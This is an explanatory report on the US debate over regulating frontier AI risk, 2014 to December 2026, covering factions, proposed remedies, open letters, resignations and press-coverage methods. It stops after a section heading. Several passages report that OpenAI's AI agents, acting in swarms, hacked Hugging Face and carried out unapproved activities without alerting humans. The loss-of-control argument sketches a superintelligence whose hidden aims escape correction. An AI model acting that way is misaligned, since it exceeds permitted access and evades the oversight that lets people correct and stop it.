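# The public debate over controlling AI risks in the United States: how it developed and who drives it

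## What the debate is about and who takes part

Americans have argued since about 2014 over whether and how government should control the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For about the first eight years, the argument stayed within a small circle of researchers, philosophers and donors. It widened quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the midterm elections of November 2026 candidates for Congress were arguing about it publicly. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies make. The American developers mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, along with Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use.

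Supporters of tighter rules want binding requirements for these developers, ranging from accident reporting to bans on certain systems. Supporters of lighter rules want voluntary measures, or one limited national standard in place of many state laws. Each group includes people who disagree on most other questions.

### The risks in dispute

The easiest risk to picture is misuse, in which a person uses a capable model to break into computer systems, commit fraud or make a biological or chemical weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, has chapters on all of these under the heading "malicious use".

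Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop what an AI system does. The argument for worrying about it is roughly that companies give their models longer tasks with less supervision, including some of the work of building the next model. Supervision also gets harder as the models improve, a point Nat Purser, who works for an institute that promotes AI audits, made in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If a developer then builds a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual work, its makers might not discover that its aims differ from theirs until it is too late to do anything about it. People in this debate mostly use "catastrophic risk" to mean mass death or damage on a national or larger scale, whether from misuse or loss of control.

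Every step of that argument is disputed. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, akin to electricity, and object to treating it like a separate species. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) had carried out unapproved activities. According to KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. This is evidence that AI systems can escape supervision for a while, but much weaker evidence that a system could do so permanently.

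Other critics care most about present harms, such as biased facial recognition and hiring software, surveillance, exploited workers and environmental damage from data centres. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe how researchers with these concerns objected to a 2023 open letter on catastrophic risk because they thought it drew attention away from harms the industry was already causing. Job loss is hard to classify as either a present or a future harm. Many populists treat it as the central danger, while the investor Marc Andreessen has argued that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed.

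These risks are difficult to write into law because they are hard to define and measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in a critique of one proposed federal framework, points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. It adds that the framework's provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the phrase "severe risk", which the framework doesn't define. As a precedent, it cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still hadn't settled on a definition of an incident that companies must report.

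### The remedies

The mildest binding remedy is disclosure. A developer must publish a document, often partly redacted, describing which severe harms its models might cause and what it does to prevent them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, found that most of them require this, along with testing for dangerous capabilities and reducing the dangers found. Many also require developers to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, for example, gives them 72 hours.

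Disclosure relies on a company's own account of itself. The usual remedy is a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a developer's safety claims. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues for audits by certified independent groups, backed by criminal and civil penalties. Liability instead makes the developer pay after the damage is done, in an amount set by a court. It suits ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones, since no company could pay for a disaster on a national scale.

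Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get the government's permission before they act. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, complains that the Trump administration already runs a "de facto" licensing system for AI models without proper limits. The center would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosures, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. People who favour strong powers over AI companies can therefore also worry about who would hold those powers.

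Some lawmakers would also require companies to keep a "kill switch" that can stop their own systems in an emergency. The advocacy group Irreplaceable wants a pause in frontier development to give Congress time to catch up. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The lightest measures are voluntary promises, such as the accord on auditors and internal controls that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026.

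Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is an issue in all of these. Industry has wanted it for years because companies dislike facing fifty sets of rules, so lawmakers can offer it in a trade. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a House draft of June 2026 as such a trade, with a federal version of the most ambitious state laws in exchange for overriding many state laws. Much depends on whether the federal rule is a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor. A company that wants one light standard gains little from a floor, since states could still go beyond it.

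### The participants

In one of the more useful surveys of the field, *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts six factions: AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists (from Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again"), the Tech Right and the Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. Kate Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which helps progressive organisations adopt new technology, and she writes as a progressive whose politics are close to the AI Populists. A conservative would probably divide the left into fewer groups and the right into more. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds three camps on the right alone: sceptics, techno-optimists, and a large persuadable middle that includes most elected Republicans.

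Safety advocates want binding rules on frontier developers because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic. The best known are researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Much of the early money came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and that came to rank AI among the gravest dangers to humanity. KBIA treats effective altruists and safety advocates as separate factions, reasoning that the former fund the work and the latter do it. The distinction is not always clear. KBIA's guide lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the effective altruists, while an earlier edition of Gage's *The AI Factions* places him in AI Safety, as a purist who wants to shut frontier development down and opposes those willing to work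 with the companies. The disagreement over working with the companies seems to matter more than how the factions are labeled.

Critics focused on present harms include Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the flaws of language models, and the AI Now Institute, whose *Artificial Power* treats the market power of the largest technology firms as central to the problem. The AI Populists share this concern with power and have brought it into electoral politics, with help from teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They joined the debate only recently. As late as February 2026, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argued that much of the American left had dismissed advanced AI as a word-guessing program, with Sanders a rare exception. Organised labour is still split because the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring.

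On the populist right, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri object to lost jobs, harm to children and the political power of technology companies. Bannon and Sanders both called for restrictions at a Washington conference in September 2026. Their programmes would be hard to combine, because Sanders wants a treaty with China and Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI altogether.

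Much of the opposition comes from investors. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz founded the super PAC Leading the Future with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future's backers argue that AI will bring abundance, and that regulation would protect today's leading firms and help China. Policy groups make a related case with less fervour, and not all of them are on the right. Adam Kovacevich, whose industry group Chamber of Progress leans centre-left, said in WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that state laws were creating a muddled national standard by default.

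The frontier companies don't fit neatly into any one camp. Anthropic builds frontier models and also funds campaigns to regulate them, which some safety advocates call hypocrisy and others call their best hope. At OpenAI, Brockman funds one side of the debate, while some employees give to groups on the other. When any company asks for rules, sceptics suspect regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a given rule is good.

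Smaller groups can be just as hard to place. Alliance for a Better Future is socially conservative, according to The American Conservative, and its adviser Brad Littlejohn told the magazine that unconstrained AI development was like a runaway train. But Gage lists the group as pro-AI and an ally of Leading the Future. Humans First claims to represent Trump's base against data centres, but Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that conservative outlets have disowned it and critics accuse it of being a left-aligned front. The word "safety" adds to the confusion because it means preventing extinction to one faction, preventing discrimination to another and protecting children to a third, while the Tech Right often sees it as a cover for regulatory capture.

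Elected officials mostly adopt these positions late. In September 2026 the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for Congress to act immediately. Each leader had party members who disagreed with him, particularly on preemption, where some Republicans defend states' right to make their own laws.

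### From 2014 to December 2026

Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wider readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, leading effective altruists had come to consider rogue AI the most pressing existential threat of the next century by 2019. Their main funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose money came mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

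In 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, open letters from researchers and executives brought catastrophic AI risk to the general public's attention. In 2024 the debate moved to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt to impose safety duties on frontier AI developers.

In 2025 the federal government under Trump pulled back from regulating AI while states moved ahead. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. California and New York then passed laws on frontier AI, and in December Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. In *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) thought this order had made it clearer who stood on which side ahead of the midterms.

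The pace of the debate changed in 2026. In June, an executive order on advanced AI followed what Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* calls a laissez-faire period. The disclosures about runaway agents came over the summer. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

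As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models. House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading House bill may now set minimum federal rules that override only weaker state laws. The bill's Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. According to AP, lawmakers have not settled the preemption of state laws or which core ideas belong in a final bill. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, but most legislation needs 60 votes. Trump, who prefers what he calls "self-policing", can still veto bills.

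### What different kinds of evidence can tell

The evidence about who drives the debate is very uneven. An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is weak evidence of a mandate for frontier rules, because a voter angry about a data centre and an electricity bill would have given the same answer. The poll also provides little evidence about salience in general, meaning how much an issue matters to people as distinct from what they think about it.

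| Evidence | Question it can answer | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Who took which position, and when | Taking the stated reason for the real motive |
| Press coverage | What journalists put before the public | Reading the volume of coverage as public concern |
| Surveys | What people answer when someone asks | Mistaking agreement for salience |
| Experiments | Whether a message changes people's answers | Assuming that the change lasts or alters votes |
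| Financial records | Who paid whom, and how much | Treating spending as proof of influence |
| Election results | Who won, and where | Crediting one issue or donor for a national swing |
| Legislative records | Who asked for which change, and what passed | Overlooking what people agreed in private |
| Historical comparison | How long earlier dangers waited for rules | Picking the cases that suit the argument |

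## Open letters, essays and resignations

Open letters, essays and resignation notes are the easiest evidence in this debate to check, because each has a date, a text and at least one name. A signature proves that someone was willing to state a position publicly on that day, but it is poor evidence of their motives or later behavior. In March 2023, for example, Elon Musk signed a call for AI developers to pause their largest training runs and also incorporated his own AI company, xAI. He may have feared the technology, or he may have wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up, and his signature is consistent with either motive.

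Signature counts don't measure a profession's opinion, because organisers choose whom to approach and nobody publishes a list of those who declined. Signatures can also be fake. Pranksters added the names of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Meta scientist Yann LeCun to the March 2023 letter before its organisers tightened their checks.

### From research to a pause, 2015 to 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies, organised the first of these letters in January 2015. Its signers wanted more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", but asked nothing of governments. An attached paper listed research topics. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The press concentrated on Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, but Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, LeCun and the founders of the AI company DeepMind also signed.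 Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for the research, and by that summer it had chosen 37 teams to fund. The signers got what they requested faster than those of any later letter in this debate, partly because the request cost AI companies nothing and one rich signer could meet it.

Two years later the institute gathered researchers at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that systems able to improve themselves should be strictly controlled. Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed. The principles had no enforcement mechanism, and the companies went on to compete hard.

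The institute's next major letter came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signers called on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Bengio, Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first thousand or so signers, and the total later passed 30,000. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign either, because he thought six months was far too short. No leading developer announced a pause.

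At the start of May, Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and several hundred others signed it. This time Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed too, probably largely because the statement didn't commit their companies to any action. The organisers had kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all agree to it.

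Seven companies gave the Biden administration voluntary safety promises that July, and in October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which Trump later rescinded. The statement may have helped bring about both, but the order of events doesn't show that it did, since the White House had already called in Altman, Amodei and other executives on May 4, almost four weeks before the statement appeared.

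### Employees speak up, and others ask for a ban

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Journalists then revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to disparage it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published what became known as the "right to warn" letter, which was partly about the right to publish such documents. According to The Hill, six of the 13 withheld their names.

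The thirteen signatories wanted AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism on matters of risk, and to support "a culture of open criticism". They also wanted anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards and regulators, and a promise not to retaliate against staff who went public after those channels had failed. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. The signatories were few, but they knew how the companies worked and had something to lose. OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements before the letter appeared, so the press coverage in May deserves at least some of the credit for that change. California passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers the following year.

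In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand in its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined this time by Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. None of the frontier companies' chief executives signed.

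Because the 2025 statement is conditional, someone could sign it while believing that superintelligence will one day be safe and welcome, and wanting only proof beforehand. Signing it is therefore not an endorsement of the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have since proposed, which would outlaw superintelligence permanently.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which the institute lists among its own projects, drew endorsements from organisations as well as individuals. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorsed it. So did the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and several AI safety groups. The declaration is about keeping humans in charge of AI, which is broad enough to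 cover both a union's worries about jobs and a church's worries about children. The endorsements are good evidence that the leaders of these organisations now want to appear together, but weaker evidence that their members care about frontier models.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The Next Web reported 1,134 signers at launch, and the number passed 1,300 within a week. Reuters names the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as supporters.

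The signers argue that AI companies believe they may soon be able to automate AI research, and that models that help build better models could advance faster than people can understand or control them. They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting, although all of them would be better off cooperating. The remedy is a way for each side to check that the others are slowing down too, which nobody has built.

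The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) puts it, so a person could sign while thinking that a slowdown would never be needed.

Signers of the same short open letter held different views on slowing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, a safety advocate who blogs as thezvi, collected their explanations in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. An OpenAI colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and Leo Gao wrote that survival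 required slowing down.

The names were unusually senior. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Leike, by now at Anthropic, signed as well. Very few came from Musk's company. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the signatures with the number of employees each company has on LinkedIn:

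| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

That is about 4 percent overall. The LinkedIn totals probably include sales, legal and office staff whom nobody asked to sign, in which case the figure understates support among researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. The letter doesn't show whether most AI company employees want a slowdown.

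The "right to warn" signers had complained about their employers, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI. An employee who signed in July therefore took much less risk than one who signed in 2024.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the statement clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He objected to the opening, where the signers say that a better future is "not guaranteed". He said that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that engineers with such doubts about a bridge would close it. He also thought "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous, since a reader would think of hacking incidents while a signer might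 mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a blunter text would have lost important signers. He is probably right, but the wording leaves readers unable to tell how many of the signers share Soares's fears.

On August 4, Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced his support in his office's *STATEMENT* (2026). He cited the letter in favour of "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which its signers had not requested. Politicians can use a letter's signatures to support demands the signers did not make, so the text is worth checking whenever a politician cites one.

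A person or company's reasons for refusing to sign can also be informative. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed another open letter that July, a defence of open AI development. Three days later the company published its own position. It said it had never sought a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but stressed the danger of authoritarian governments and criminals using powerful AI.

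### September 2026

On September 4 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it among themselves, and third parties would verify it. The letter said the framework was no substitute for government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

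Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached over 100 million people overnight. Sanders promptly said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development.

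According to Fortune's headline, Coxon quit over what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but those three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expected that it would have to as the pressure grew, since a company in a race has to "cut corners". His direct evidence concerned what colleagues believed. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* summarises his view that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them well but felt obliged to race in case someone less careful won.

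Coxon's motive is easier to defend than most. Anthropic's shares vest after six months, so he left with none, and a higher valuation would not have made him richer. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who stayed at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Alignment is the work of making a model's aims match those of its makers, so Hubinger was speaking about his own job. Coxon's lack of shares and Hubinger's agreement make it hard to dismiss the fear as an invention of Anthropic's marketing department, though they don't show that the forecast of extinction is true.

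Coxon was hopeful about coordination between American laboratories, because he thought the summer's incidents had made agreements more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and said that doing so might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. On September 12, Amodei published an essay whose title borrowed the July letter's phrase. He had been issuing warnings for some time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered a 38-page essay of his in January on the "real danger" of damage to civilisation. In September he went further, wanting the industry, including his own company, to go slower.

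Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. Since about the summer, he says, AI had been advancing much faster because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar aims but greater abilities might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a guess by someone with access to unreleased models, and he presents it as a worry. His plan had three steps:

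1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back can break antitrust law, so this step needs help from government.
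3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that the pause proposed in 2023 made "little sense". He argues that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His point is fair for laboratory research, but the 2023 signers also wanted outside audits and new regulators, which take years to build regardless of what the models can do. Three and a half years later, Amodei was asking for much the same institutions.

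Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei within hours. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the replies. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and the next day he added that the companies could start without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Hassabis agreed that development needed to slow. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI and that open models should thrive. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, questioned Amodei's motives.

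Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main holdout among the chief executives. On September 15 he implied that the industry had no need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, so the company's leaders did not all agree.

Altman had made a promise that outsiders could check later, while Musk's statement that "Dario is right" committed him to nothing. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign.

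Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis, including that a race among a few unrestrained companies for customers and investors was likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he objected to letting those companies write the rules, especially when Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. His question about who should set the pace still matters even if Amodei is completely sincere.

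On September 28 more than twenty researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper on the speed of AI progress. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they reported tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. A joint paper commits people to more than a joint letter does, because co-authors usually have to agree on an argument and its evidence. It was also unusual for academics who had long warned about AI companies to write with those companies' senior scientists.

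### The statements of late November

More such statements followed the Democrats' midterm victory. In late November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that the industry should stop treating it as inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as saying that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to act very differently. The same article quotes Hinton as saying that Congress has "maybe a year" to act.

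On November 30 Amodei turned his three steps into proposals for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first and that careful developers can do so safely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles. Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model, start using it internally or release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The law would require evaluators inside every frontier company.

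The most novel principle would limit the speed of self-improvement. After a developer finished a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to build the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. The fifth principle would stop developers from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Its effect would depend largely on those levels, which Amodei did not specify. He also wanted the federal law to set minimum rather than maximum requirements, and said it shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits.

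He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These are actions rather than opinions, but the account comes from Anthropic, and he called the company's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. The delay also complicates the July letter's argument, because it suggests that competition does not make it impossible for one company to slow down alone. It is still plausible that no company can slow down very much, or for very long.

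Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement the same day. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), these limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies could compare scores only if they all used the same text, and a model that predicts text well is not necessarily a dangerous agent. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Brockman also helped found Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigns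 against strict AI rules, which shows the limits of such statements.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's ideas had been poorly received outside Anthropic. On the left, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that safety experts argued his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Casar repeated his demand for a ban. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risks very small. Anthropic's strategy of leading by example depends on this claim, because if even the most careful company is not careful enough, getting others to match it mainly adds another fast competitor.

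### How the requests and the signatories changed

| Date | Statement | Request | Who signed or wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities letter | More safety research | Over 8,000, led by academics, with some company scientists and Musk |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | A pause of at least six months in training beyond GPT-4 | Over 30,000, including academics and technology figures |
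| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | No specific measure | Several hundred, including academics and three frontier chief executives |
| June 2024 | "Right to warn" | Freedom to criticise employers | 13 current and former company employees |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibition until scientists and the public agree | Over 50,000, including academics, politicians and celebrities |
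| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for a coordinated slowdown | 1,134 company employees at launch |
| September 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Embedded evaluators and a coordinated slowdown | Amodei, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis |
| November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | A law with waiting periods and capability thresholds | Amodei |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's statement | Shared limits on superintelligence | Altman and Brockman |

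The change was less tidy than the table suggests. Company scientists were already involved in 2015, and the people who want a prohibition kept calling for one after the companies began to talk about pacing. There are now two campaigns, one to ban superintelligence and one to approach it more slowly, and Hinton and Bengio have put their names to documents that support both. Axios describes a cause that has passed from sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres to co-founders and chief scientists.

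Two explanations for why executives joined in are plausible. Amodei says the technology changed, as models became able to do serious damage and then some of them did. The other explanation is that the requests became easier to sign. Executives avoided the pause of 2023 and the prohibition of 2025, which would have stopped their work, and supported the extinction statement and the July letter, which wouldn't have. The wording clearly mattered in July, when OpenAI helped shape it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because by November Amodei was asking for a law that could block his own company's training runs, though in 2023 he had declined to sign a request for a six-month pause.

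### Researchers who dissent

The best-known researchers who reject these warnings do so for different reasons. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, signed the 2015 research letter but none of the calls for a pause or a ban. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". His main argument is that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learn from text and lack an adequate model of the physical world, so making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling them "not a viable path" to it. He now runs a company that is trying a different approach.

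If LeCun is right, superintelligence is further off than Amodei and Coxon believe, and a ban on it would be premature. His argument is a weaker answer to concerns about nearer dangers, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without human-level intelligence in his sense.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, agrees with LeCun about the limits of language models but, unlike LeCun, concludes that an unreliable technology in wide use is reason enough for regulation. He signed the 2023 pause letter, and that May he sat beside Altman in the Senate and argued for a government agency to oversee AI. In early September 2026, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he disputed the claim that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was an artificial general intelligence, meaning one that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

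Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender think the debate is about the wrong risks. They and two co-authors of their 2021 paper on language models answered the pause letter within days. They wrote that the harms from "so-called AI" are real and present, and result from the acts of people and corporations. They listed the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few hands. They thought the letter's talk of powerful digital minds helped the companies by making their products sound impressive and hiding who was responsible for them. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and document their systems, and they wanted the people most affected by those systems to have a say. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna expanded the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, where they describe people who warn of AI doom and people who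 sell AI as believers in the same myth.

The harm at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was awkward for Gebru and Bender's position, because it was a real, present harm caused by the behaviour that the pause letter's signers had worried about. Gebru and Bender could reply that a corporation built and ran those agents and should be held responsible for what they did. They also still have older demands that neither Amodei's three steps nor his five principles would meet, such as making companies disclose their training data and protect the workers who label it.

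## Press coverage and the incidents that drew it

Researchers study what the press has told Americans about AI through content analysis, sorting a large number of articles by fixed rules and counting the results. They choose outlets and dates, search for words such as "artificial intelligence", and discard articles that mention the subject only in passing. They then define categories for an article's topic, its tone, the risks it mentions and the people it quotes, and coders apply these categories to each article.

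At least two coders label some of the same articles independently, to test whether people can apply the categories consistently. One common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means the coders always agreed, and 0 means they did no better than chance. Several recent studies use a language model to label most of the articles and test it against human coders on a sample. The usual score for that test is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of articles the model put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of articles belonging in the category that the model found).

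### Coverage before ChatGPT

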